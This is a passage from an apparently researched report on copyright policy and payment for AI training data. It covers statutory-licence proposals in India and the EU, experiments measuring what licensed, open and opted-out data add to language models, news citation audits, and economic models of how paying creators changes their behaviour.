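In December 2025 a committee under India's commerce ministry proposed something close to Peukert's plan. Developers would automatically get a licence to train on any work they could lawfully access, and would pay a share of their revenue once they sold a product. A government-appointed panel would set the rate. A single non-profit body would collect the money and divide it among rightsholders, who could not withhold their works. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented and asked for an exception that would let developers train without paying.

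Developers would get legal certainty in return for the royalty. India has no general fair use defence like America's, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises practitioners to assume that the country's copyright exceptions do not cover unlicensed mining of protected works.

### Losing the power to refuse

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Can creators refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
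| Peukert's statutory licence | AI companies, from sales, and through them users | Creators, through a collecting system | No |
| Open Future's levy | Companies selling AI services | Creators, shared and public projects, public AI | Yes, if the EU keeps its opt-out |
| Gans's compensation | Providers whose models cause large losses | Creators who prove those losses | No |
| India's mandatory licence | Developers, from revenue | Rightsholders, through one body | No |

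In 2001 an American appeals court refused to let Napster, a music-sharing service, keep operating by paying a compulsory royalty, partly because copyright holders would lose the ability to refuse a licence or negotiate its terms. Peukert replies that an owner who withdraws a work ignores the harm to everyone who uses the resulting AI. He also argues that owners' bargaining power is bad for society as a whole, since the licensing market that is best for creators is worth $35 billion a year less to society than the statutory licence.

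That is a reasonable answer if people refuse only to get a higher price. But a songwriter may not want a machine to imitate her at any price, and a collective of the kind Vincent and colleagues propose might sell only to companies that accept limits on how they use their models. A statutory licence would prevent the songwriter from refusing and the collective from setting those limits. Many countries also give authors moral rights, such as the right to be credited and to object to distortions of their work. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) found that none of the policy documents it examined applied these rights to training.

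Many contributors have little power to lose, though, because an employer or a platform already decides whether to license their work. Some of them could do better under a statutory scheme if it paid them directly. In a companion study for the Parliament, the legal scholar Nicola Lucchi recommends a right to payment that creators cannot sign away. Publishers and independent authors who still control their work would lose the most.

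Lawmakers could attach conditions to a statutory licence, such as disclosure of training data or limits on imitating living artists. Contributors would then depend on the kind of regulation that Vincent and colleagues doubt would be enough.

### What the European Parliament decided

Three months after Peukert finished his study, the European Parliament took nearly the opposite position. On 10 March 2026, it adopted *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a non-binding resolution, by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The resolution lists Lucchi's study among its sources but not Peukert's.

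The resolution favours voluntary licences, including collective ones for each sector, and states that rightsholders must remain free to refuse and set their own price. For news, it suggests that a collective organisation could represent all publishers by default, though any publisher could choose to negotiate alone.

In its resolution, the Parliament opposes any framework in which AI companies obtain "a global licence" for training "in exchange for a flat-rate payment", and says the value of works should come from good-faith negotiations. But according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Axel Voss, the German member who led the work on the resolution, had used an explanatory statement to urge an immediate flat-rate fee of 5 to 7 percent of global turnover. The adopted text does not include that figure. Voss's use of "flat-rate" for a percentage of turnover suggests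 that the Parliament's objection would also cover a royalty like Peukert's.

In the same paragraph, however, the Parliament asks the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to look for a way to require payment by law for past uses where no licensing market could yet exist. This obligation would last until wider reforms took effect.

Keller doubts that voluntary licensing will work. He argues that rightsholders can already negotiate together, but developers have little reason to pay while training on public material carries little legal risk. Measures in the resolution could raise that risk. If a company failed to disclose its training data properly, courts would presume that it had used a rightsholder's work unless the company proved otherwise. The Parliament also wants to keep models off the EU market if their training breaches EU copyright rules, even if the training takes place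 abroad. These measures would give rightsholders more bargaining power, but mostly those that can afford to go to court.

Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework* notes that any compulsory scheme would also face legal obstacles that Peukert's study largely leaves aside. International copyright treaties allow exceptions only in special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its author. If selling training licences has become a normal way to earn money from books or news, a law that replaced those sales with a fixed royalty might fail that test.

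The European Commission responded cautiously in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). It says it is preparing a review of the 2019 copyright directive, including the exception that developers rely on for training. It promises to "explore the need" for measures that would make licences easier to agree, and to look at ways to help rightsholders enforce their rights. It is also finishing a study of a central opt-out register, which would use digital fingerprints to recognise works wherever they appear online. It makes no commitment to a levy, a statutory licence or payment for past training. The register would make it easier for rightsholders to refuse the use of their work, a power that Peukert's plan would remove.

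## What models learn from licensed, open and missing data

Peukert's model includes the number of works developers can use but not their contents. Researchers can test how the contents of particular sources affect AI models by training them with and without those sources. If the models' scores barely differ, developers have little reason to pay for those sources.

### Norwegian books and newspapers

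In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian rightsholders told the government they wanted compensation if developers trained models on their works. The culture ministry asked the National Library of Norway to find out how much such works improve a model. The library had already digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the country's newspapers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting project, Mímir, in which the researchers trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each.

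Researchers assembled two collections of text. The base corpus had 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code, government reports, and books and newspapers that were free to use. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, including books and newspapers that publishers control. The researchers trained one model from scratch on each corpus. Each model processed about 256 billion tokens, which took about three passes through the base corpus and about two through the extended corpus.

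The researchers then ran 28 tests covering nine skills, such as translation, summarising and Norwegian grammar, and added up the nine scores, each out of 100. The base model scored 414 points and the extended model 442, a gain of 6.73 percent. They also trained copies of the finished base model further on particular kinds of publishers' text to see which kinds helped.

| Text added | Words (billions) | Change in total score |
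|---|---|---|
| Everything in the extended corpus, from scratch | 42.0 | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Translated books | 4.7 | −1.07% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |

(The figure for translated books follows from the detailed scores, although the researchers describe fiction as the only category that lowered the total.)

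Newspapers improved the model's overall results, but they don't seem to have taught it much news, since its world knowledge score rose by less than half a point. On these tests, they mainly supplied a large amount of carefully edited Norwegian. The model's score for Norwegian language, which covers commas, grammar and idioms, rose from 38 to 58, and its translation score rose from 42 to 53. The other seven scores fell slightly in total, so these two gains account for more than the whole improvement.

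Newspapers and nonfiction also overlapped, like the two newspapers in the earlier example. Newspapers alone raised the score by 6.37 percent and nonfiction alone by 3.22 percent, but together they raised it by only 6.52 percent. A developer that already had the newspapers would gain almost nothing from the nonfiction. The Shapley values would be about 4.8 percentage points for newspapers and 1.7 for nonfiction.

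Training on fiction made the model's writing more varied and readable, raising its score for those qualities by nearly 8 percent. But no test required the model to write a story, plot or dialogue, so the result reflects the choice of tests as much as the value of novels. De la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that they need better tests to judge what fiction contributes.

#### Does the gain survive earlier training?

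Because few developers train a model from scratch, the researchers also trained two models on the same two corpora starting from the weights of Mistral 7B, which had already learned from a large, mostly English collection. The model trained on the base corpus scored 480.3 and the one trained on the extended corpus scored 483.0, a gain of 0.6 percent, compared with 6.73 percent when training from scratch. The researchers say it would take more testing to know whether any real difference remained. Before the Norwegian training, Mistral 7B scored 448, already higher than the model trained from scratch on all the publishers' works.

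Two explanations are plausible, and they have very different consequences for payment. One is that Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more text of any kind made little difference. The other is that Mistral's undisclosed training data already included much of the same Norwegian material, in which case the publishers' works did improve the model but the experiment couldn't detect it. De la Rosa and colleagues can't tell which is right, and regret not having used a starting model with public training data.

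The researchers also gave the four main models further training on nearly 5,000 examples of instructions with good answers, which research assistants had written or collected. This raised the base model's score by 31 points, more than the 28 points gained from the extended corpus. It also cut the extended corpus's advantage from 28 points to 13. The two gains are not quite comparable, because the examples taught the model how to respond to a task rather than teaching it Norwegian. But a developer who wanted a better score on these tests could have got it by hiring a few assistants to produce such examples.

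#### What else could explain the gain

The two corpora differ in more than the publishers' works. To keep the balance of languages constant, the researchers added foreign text and code along with the Norwegian text, so about 15 billion of the 42 billion extra words came from other sources. The extended model may have benefited partly from more varied material with less repetition.

The models for newspapers, fiction and other kinds of text also had 10,000 more training steps than the base model they were compared with. The researchers do not list a control that spent those extra steps on more of the base corpus, so longer training could account for some of the newspapers' 6.37 percent. The 32-point lead of newspapers over fiction is more reliable, because both models had the extra steps. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one model for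 each kind of text.

Mímir therefore gives decent evidence that publishers' text helps a model learn a small language when the developer has little other text to use, but much weaker evidence that a large multilingual model would be noticeably worse without it. The project still had practical effects. After hearing the results, some rightsholders asked to reinterpret earlier agreements on their newspapers, and an agreement on payment followed. The library removed about a billion words of newspapers from the base corpus before releasing any models, and the models it released did about as well as the originals.

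### English from openly licensed text

A developer could also avoid the question of payment by training only on text that anyone may use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects nearly 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, old books, Wikipedia, program code and transcripts of YouTube videos. It contains only works in the public domain or under licences that allow any use, even commercial. It leaves out several large collections because of "license laundering", in which somebody reposts another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant.

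In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained small models, with 1.7 billion weights, on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on their filtered version of the Common Pile did better on every test than those trained on three earlier open datasets. One of the three was Common Corpus, the source of the sample that Sindlinger and colleagues found so poor in facts, so careful selection can make up for some of that weakness. Compared with a model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, the Common Pile model did as well or slightly better on science and exam questions but worse on most other tests. On one test of everyday situations, it scored 39.9 percent to the FineWeb model's 48.2. Its slight lead on exam questions means little, because both models scored about 29 percent and guessing would score 25.

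Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, both called Comma, each with 7 billion weights. They compared each with models of the same size that had processed the same number of tokens of mostly unlicensed text. The table gives percentage scores on some of the tests, including those of Qwen3 8B, a much more heavily trained Chinese model.

| Test | Llama (1 trillion tokens) | Comma (1 trillion) | Llama 2 (2 trillion) | Comma (2 trillion) | Qwen3 8B (36 trillion) |
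|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 77.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 19.9 | 36.5 | 26.1 | 44.2 | 94.5 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 76.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 77.0 |
| Practical tasks (PIQA) | 77.2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 78.2 |
| Average of 11 tests | 53.4 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 71.3 |

Comma does better than the Llama models on exams and programming, and its average is slightly higher. A DeepSeek model with the same training budget as the larger Comma beat it with an average of 58.8. But Comma is far behind the Llama models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description, often of an ordinary activity. Doubling the training hardly narrowed the gap.

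Kandpal and colleagues point to research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport, which are scarce in the Common Pile. The most visible gap in a model trained only on open text comes from a lack of amateur writing, and current data deals pay almost none of the people who produce it. A licence with a large newspaper group would not obviously teach a model practical tasks such as bleeding a radiator. A licence with Reddit might, but the money would go to Reddit rather than to the people who wrote the posts.

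The open text also took work to produce, some of it paid and some unpaid. Research papers made up about a third of Comma's training mixture, and universities and governments had already paid most of the researchers who wrote them. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied another 13 percent for free. Professional news made up only 0.04 percent, even though Comma's developers found 20 news outlets that publish under suitable licences and repeated their articles six times.

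The comparison with Llama is less controlled than the one between the small models. Llama is from early 2023, while the Comma team had access to later training methods and chose to include a lot of code. Comma shows that open text was enough to build a model about as good as those of 2023. It doesn't show that unlicensed text adds nothing, since a model trained on both open and unlicensed text with equally modern methods might have done better.

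There is also too little open text to train a model this way at today's scale. After filtering, the Common Pile contains about 460 billion distinct tokens, or 3 percent of what Meta used for Llama 3. To train Comma on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources as many as 16 times, and they expected diminishing returns from so much repetition. About half of the collection was written since 2020, so the supply is growing, but developers who want tens of trillions of tokens would still need other material.

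### When websites opt out

Most developers face the less drastic choice of whether to leave out websites whose owners object. A site can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, and many more sites have done so since 2023. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the collection's tokens by 8 percent.

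The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each version of the data. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5 percent, and the one trained without the objecting sites averaged 42.8 percent. The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers as well, whether or not the publishers had objected, which took out about another 4 percent of the tokens. A model trained on what remained averaged 42.6 percent.

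In Peukert's model, losing 8 percent of all works would reduce the value of AI by about 21 percent. The experiment showed no sign of a loss that large. Test scores are a poor measure of what users would pay, but the result supports the suspicion that the model overstates the loss from missing works, at least when those works are spread across many subjects.

One reason is that copies of a website's text remain on other sites after the website is removed from the data. Removing the objecting sites reduced the share of documents containing a long passage from the New York Times by only a quarter, because blogs had reposted articles and other sites had quoted them. Medical news sites, similarly, often carry the same university press release. An owner who opts out or refuses to sell therefore withdraws much less than it might expect.

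The model trained without the objecting sites was worse, however, at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead it. Fan and colleagues also added the missing material late in training, after a model had processed 1.6 trillion tokens. Adding news, or mathematics and science, made no consistent difference. Adding medical sites raised the score from 61.4 to 63.0 percent on one set of biomedical questions, and from 44.5 to 46.9 percent on another set, covering public health and science.

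The medical sites, including WebMD and the journals of the American Medical Association, supplied about 10 billion tokens, while the ten news sites supplied about 1 billion. Medical data may have shown an effect mainly because there was ten times as much of it, so the result doesn't establish that medical publishers have more to sell than newspapers. The mathematics and science sites supplied only 1.4 billion tokens, and the researchers say a model this small couldn't do the reasoning needed to test that data properly.

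The researchers also wrote 1,000 four-option questions about events and details in New York Times articles. The model trained on all the data answered 28.9 percent correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for the model trained without the objecting sites. Guessing would get 25 percent, so neither model did much better than that, and the 1.4-point difference between them could easily be chance. After much longer training, adding news back made no difference to scores on these questions.

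A Swiss project that included several of the same researchers has since applied the rule to a much larger model. Apertus, released in September 2025, has up to 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers removed data from sites that had opted out, including pages collected before the site objected. On multilingual tests, it rivalled some models built without that restriction. Apertus is not openly licensed in the way Comma is, because its developers treated sites that had not opted out as having given permission. But it shows that a public institution can build a capable model while respecting opt-outs.

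### Why larger models may differ

A frontier model is hundreds of times larger than the models in these experiments, and size changes how a model learns from rare material. Fan and colleagues note that larger models memorise more readily. On their New York Times questions, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights did no better than guessing, while one with 7 billion scored 36 percent.

Model size could make missing sources either more or less important. Suppose a small model needs to see a fact in 20 documents before it can recall it, while a large model needs only 3. When publishers withdraw their work, the effect on recall can then differ from one fact to another, depending on how many documents still contain each fact.

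| | Documents before | Documents after | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact | 30 | 15 | Loses the fact | Keeps it |
| An obscure fact | 5 | 1 | Never learned it | Loses the fact |

An experiment with small models would miss the loss of the obscure fact, and it would show a loss of the well-known fact when a frontier developer would see none. Most tests of general knowledge ask about well-known facts, so they could easily make specialist archives seem worthless. The findings of a local court reporter or a journal on rare diseases are more like the obscure fact, and they are also less likely to be copied elsewhere.

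Limited evidence from stronger models points the other way. When Fan and colleagues gave their New York Times questions to DeepSeek-R1, it answered 91.7 percent correctly without seeing the articles and 99.0 percent with them. GPT-4o answered 89.8 percent correctly without them. The models may have trained on the articles, learned the facts elsewhere or inferred the likely answers. DeepSeek-R1 had also written the questions, which could have made them easier for it. Even so, licensing the articles could have improved the score only a little.

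All three experiments also compare pretraining data and involve little or no post-training, which now accounts for much of a model's skill. The effect of the 5,000 Norwegian instructions suggests that post-training can hide differences in pretraining. It may not hide all of them, because a few thousand examples can teach a model to answer politely in Norwegian but can't teach it the history of every Norwegian village.

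The case for paying is therefore strongest where a source is large in its field and hard to replace. That may be true of newspapers in a small language and of some medical archives. It seems least true of national news in English, which most of the publicly known deals cover. However, no archive can replace English-language publishers' reporting on new events.

### Recent news and retrieval licences

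Chatbots depend on retrieval for news this fresh, and this is where access to sources has its clearest effect. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories in six languages and put them to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, usually within a day of publication. The best chatbots answered more than 90 percent correctly. When the researchers turned off web search for some models, accuracy fell from between 89 and 97 percent to between 51 and 61 percent. (With five options, guessing would get 20 percent, so the models could evidently rule out some of the wrong answers.)

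More than 70 percent of the chatbots' errors came from failing to find the right source. When they found it, they nearly always answered correctly. Access and search therefore matter more for recent news than what the model learned in training, so a retrieval licence could improve answers.

#### Do publishers with deals appear more often?

The largest audit comes from two companies that sell publicity tools, so they have an interest in making citations seem important. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) covers 129 million citations that seven AI search services gave in June 2026. On ChatGPT, cited pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations each, 48 percent more than the 6.9 for pages from news publishers without any deal. Google's services and Perplexity showed no advantage for the publishers that had signed with them.

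Popularity could explain the difference, since OpenAI has mostly signed large publishers that any search engine would cite often. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* makes this objection. It found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5 percent of ChatGPT's news citations but were also seven of the ten most cited news sites across all the services it studied.

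OtterlyAI and PressRanger partly deal with this by looking at publishers that had signed only with OpenAI. Those publishers received 112 percent more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT, and 45 percent more on the other services. If the 45 percent reflects their general popularity, ChatGPT cited them about 46 percent more often than popularity alone would predict (2.12 divided by 1.45). This is better evidence that the deals had an effect, but it is still only an association. OpenAI may have chosen publishers whose pages already suited ChatGPT, and one month of data can't show whether citations rose after a publisher signed.

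The clearest examples involve publishers that block crawlers, because a contract may then be the only lawful way to get their content. The Associated Press blocks all of OpenAI's crawlers but has a licence with the company, and Goodie, another firm that tracks AI citations, found that ChatGPT supplied 80 percent of the agency's citations from AI services. The BBC blocks the crawlers and has no such deal. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, examined AI answers to news questions, and its *Revealed* reports that the BBC appeared in none of ChatGPT's. *ChatGPT’s top news sources revealed* reports that the Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58 percent of them. The Telegraph appeared in 4 percent. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the choice of publishers such as the BBC to stay out.

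Even here, an OpenAI licence can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemini also relied on the Guardian more than on any other outlet. Nor does blocking crawlers always prevent an outlet from being cited. Tobitt (2026) reported in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that Perplexity often cited the BBC, although the BBC blocks its crawlers.

Leaving out a publisher does not necessarily keep its news out of a model's answers. GPT-5 still answered 85 percent of Suzgun and colleagues' BBC questions correctly, though it did worse than its main competitors. Other outlets usually report the same events, but when only one newsroom has a story, the model has no other outlet to cite. The lack of a licence may matter more to the BBC, which loses readers and credit, than to the person asking the question.

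#### What the licences add to answers

AI services cite licensed publishers mostly for product coverage, so a retrieval licence might add less journalism to AI answers than expected. In OtterlyAI and PressRanger's data, nearly 59 percent of citations to these publishers went to product rankings, buying guides and reviews, while 5 percent went to dated news articles. A publisher that wanted more citations, and perhaps more money under a deal that pays for use, would do better to publish more product reviews than to report more news.

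Citations to licensed publishers are also concentrated. Five media groups received 69 percent of them, and English-language publications received 89 percent. According to the Reuters Institute, OpenAI appears to sign one deal in each country, usually with the largest publisher. Deals may reinforce this concentration, but they did not create it. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models and found that each company's models favoured a different small group of news outlets. The outlets' quality and political leaning had no significant effect on which answers users preferred. If users don't notice better sources, developers have less reason to pay for them.

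Paying for access also doesn't ensure that a chatbot will use an article properly. In March 2025, researchers tested eight AI search tools on articles from 20 publishers and found that licensing deals didn't guarantee accurate citation, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*. Some tools invented links or cited copies on other sites. Search has improved a great deal since then, but a contract still only lets a developer fetch an article, and the developer's software has to choose the right one.

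That choice is a particular problem in smaller or less well-served languages. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other five languages. They wrote fluent Hindi, but Suzgun and colleagues found that they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often differed in detail from the original story. Licences with Hindi newspapers could help if the articles are hard to reach. But the BBC's Hindi service was already easy to find on the open web, so developers would also have to make their search systems look for Hindi sources for questions asked in Hindi.

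## How payment changes what people create and share

A better search system can find a Hindi news story only if someone has written one and put it where software can read it. Payment could affect whether people do either. But researchers have so far mostly studied creators who received nothing when AI developers obtained their work, so the findings are only indirect evidence about payment.

### Photographers on Unsplash

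Unsplash is a website where photographers post pictures that anyone can use for free. In the summer of 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 images and allowed companies to train commercial AI systems on them. The photographers were not paid and could not opt out. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares the photographers whose work was in the dataset with others whose work Unsplash left out.

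Suppose that before the release both groups uploaded 10 pictures a month, and that afterwards the included photographers uploaded 5 and the others 8. Whatever reduced the others' uploads from 10 to 8 probably affected everyone, so the researchers would attribute only the difference of 3 pictures between the groups to the dataset.

Photographers whose images were in the dataset uploaded about 40 percent fewer new images than comparable photographers and were more likely to leave the site altogether, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the university where one of the researchers works. The reaction was stronger among professionals than among casual contributors, and also among people with many images in the dataset. The gap widened after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became public and many photographers could see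 for the first time what such datasets were for.

The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. Another event in 2020 could still have affected one group more. For example, the pandemic could have kept more of the included photographers at home. But then they would probably have posted less on Instagram too, and the researchers found no significant change there. Photographers outside the dataset may also have cut back for fear of being in the next one, in which case the true reaction was stronger than 40 percent.

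The Instagram result suggests that these photographers kept taking pictures but stopped giving them to Unsplash. The fall in uploads therefore overstates the loss to the public, but not the loss to most AI developers, because any company could download the Unsplash dataset, whereas Meta owns Instagram and trains models on public posts there.

A 40 percent fall is nearly twice the 21.4 percent in Peukert's model, which also came from Unsplash uploads. If all creators cut back by 40 percent, AI would lose about 23 percent of its value under his formula, instead of 11 percent. The release had a much smaller effect on the site's contents. Esade reports that over three years it reduced the variety of new images by around 4 percent and increased repetition by 2.5 percent.

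None of this shows what payment would have done, because Unsplash paid nobody for AI use. Included photographers were three times more likely to join Unsplash+, which pays photographers and keeps their pictures out of AI training, so they may have joined for either reason. They had been giving their pictures away, so money is a less obvious motive, but the researchers did not ask them for their reasons. To separate the motives, a platform would have to offer some photographers a fee for AI use, others a right to opt out, and a third group neither.

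Evidence from two Chinese art platforms gives some reason to doubt that money alone explains creators' behavior. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* found that artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art. Both decisions signalled the platform's attitude to AI and changed how much AI art the artists had to compete with. If creators object to the attitude or the competition, a small fee for training on their work may not bring them back.

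### A model in which payment costs creators their customers

Even if payment keeps creators on a platform, it may change how they earn a living there. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, which sells creators' pictures alongside an image generator trained on those pictures. In the model, creators become richer when they are paid for training data, but they lose customers.

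The platform has two creators, one weaker and one stronger. In the paper's illustrative settings, scaled up to 1,000 customers and converted to dollars, a customer would value a picture that exactly matches their taste at $40 if it came from the weaker creator and $70 if it came from the stronger one. Customers' tastes are spread evenly between the two creators' styles. A picture loses value the further its style is from the customer's taste, by up to $100 for a customer at the opposite end. An AI trained on both creators' work produces pictures of the two creators' average quality, worth $55, but can match any customer's taste exactly.

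The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator gets 30 percent of the sales of her own work. Staying on the platform costs the weaker creator $516 and the stronger one $902. A creator who can't cover that cost leaves and takes her training data with her.

Luo and colleagues compare two sets of rules. Without payment, the platform trains on every creator's work as a condition of membership and keeps all the revenue from AI pictures. With payment, creators can opt out of training, and those who take part split 30 percent of the AI revenue equally. The figures below follow from the paper's equations.

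| | Before the AI | AI, creators unpaid | AI, creators paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI customers | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's profit | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger creator's profit | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
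| Platform's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Customers' gain | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |
| Total gain | $23,500 | $51,900 | $54,400 |

#### Why the unpaid creator keeps her customers

When contributors aren't paid, the platform keeps all of the $55 that an AI picture brings in. A creator's picture brings in $35.10, of which the platform keeps 70 percent. The platform would like to charge more for creators' pictures to push customers towards the AI. But at $35.10 the weaker creator has 49 customers, and her 30 percent share only just covers her costs. At $36 she would have 40 customers and earn $432, which wouldn't cover her costs, so she would leave.

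The AI business would fail if the weaker creator left. The AI would then train only on the stronger creator's work, and customers would need more effort to prompt it the further their tastes were from that creator's style. In the model, customers dislike this effort exactly as much as they dislike settling for the stronger creator's own pictures, so they would all make the same choice between the AI and the creator. If they chose the AI, the stronger creator would also leave and the AI would have nothing to train on. If they chose the creator, nobody would buy AI pictures. The platform would make at most about $8,600, a fifth of what it makes with both creators, so it keeps its prices low enough for the weaker creator to survive on sales.

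#### Why the paid creator loses them

When the platform shares AI revenue, the weaker creator receives about $7,600 for her data even if she sells nothing. The platform no longer has to protect her sales, so it raises the price of creators' pictures to $62.50, far more than anyone would pay for hers. She loses all her customers but still supplies training data. If she opted out, she would lose her share of the AI revenue without winning any customers back.

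Payment changes only the platform's reason for keeping creators' pictures affordable, and does not make the AI better or cheaper.

Progress in AI affects creators differently depending on whether the platform pays them for data. If a better underlying model added $15 to the value of every AI picture, a platform that doesn't pay for data would charge $15 more for AI pictures, and the creators' prices and sales would not change. A platform that pays would raise the price of the creators' pictures until every customer bought AI pictures instead. Both creators would then earn only data payments, $10,500 each before costs.

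#### Who gains and who loses

Payment benefits creators and society as a whole, because more customers get a picture that matches their taste. But customers lose nearly all their gains from the market, because the platform charges exactly what an AI picture is worth to them. Someone who switches to the AI ends up no better off than if she had bought nothing. In this example, customers were also better off before the AI existed than under either rule.

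The platform loses about $4,000 when it has to pay, but the loss depends on the creators' costs. If those costs were twice as high, an unpaid platform would have to cut the price of creators' pictures to $27.50 to keep the weaker creator in business. It would then make about $35,300, compared with $38,900 if it paid for data, so it would choose to pay. A law requiring payment therefore reduces the platform's profit only where the platform would not have paid voluntarily.

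#### How far the result applies

In the model, the unpaid creator is protected only because the AI is worthless without her. Real stock-photo sites have so many contributors that losing one more hardly matters. An unpaid photographer there could easily lose her customers and get nothing in return, which makes payment look much better than it does in the model. The model fits better if the weaker creator represents a large group of photographers who would all give up if sales fell.

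It also assumes that a creator who leaves withdraws her data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that if the platform keeps permanent rights to old pictures, it has less reason to look after the people who took them. The assumption fits licences that must be renewed and subjects where the AI needs a steady supply of new work.

The result also depends on one company selling both the creators' work and the AI's. OpenAI pays News Corp for articles, but it can't raise the price of a subscription to *The Wall Street Journal*. Such payments don't give the buyer a way to drive customers away from the seller's product, though the buyer's AI may still attract them.

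Luo and colleagues relaxed some other assumptions. The weaker creator gets some customers back if prompting the AI takes enough effort, worth more than about $36 a picture in this example. The researchers also tried dividing the creators' share by how much each one's work improves the AI, instead of equally. The weaker creator would then get about $5,550 instead of $7,600, still far more than she needs. But if her pictures added very little to the AI's quality, her share might not cover her costs. Measuring influence more accurately could therefore drive out contributors whom an equal split would keep.

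The model covers a single period and doesn't include the decision to make new pictures. Luo and colleagues leave open whether creators who live on data payments would keep producing.

### Paying by the picture

A photographer with no customers would have good reason to produce whatever the payment rule rewards. According to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026), Shutterstock shares its licensing revenue roughly in proportion to how much each person has contributed. If the platform can't tell AI images from photographs, this gives people a reason to generate thousands of images to claim a larger share. Developers would then pay for the output of other models, and training on it can make their own models worse.

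Chaimanowong proposes a bonus that depends on the type of work and how much of it the platform already has. In the model behind it, a creator can make something by hand at a cost or generate it for free. Viewers have limited attention, so each work earns less when its type is crowded. With one plausible setting, 25 works competing for 100 viewers would earn 2 units each, while 400 works would earn half a unit each. Generators produce too much of some types and too little of others. Without the bonus, most creators use the generator, and people with unusual tastes find little to look at.

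A well-chosen bonus for certain types of work makes handmade work worthwhile again without any AI detector. This assumes that someone working by hand can aim for the type that pays, while someone using a generator gets a random type. The second assumption is hard to accept for current image generators, which produce more or less what the user asks for. A person who learned that pictures of Romanian railway stations carried a bonus could generate a hundred of them in a morning.

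### Experts who make data to order

The market for commissioned data, which shows what people produce when developers pay them, is growing fast. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of figures from a company financial document. By June, its monthly revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. The $450 million a year that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give is therefore well out of date.

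About two thirds of the money, roughly $410 million in six months, goes to the contractors who do the work. That is more than half the disclosed total for the public content deals that Jia and colleagues collected. Surge AI and Scale AI sell similar services. Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale about $870 million. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale.

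Contributors' pay varies widely. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), but an advertised rate for one profession doesn't show much about what contributors typically earn. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company's network has more than five million experts. If they had shared the $410 million equally, each would have made about $80 in six months, so most probably get little or no work.

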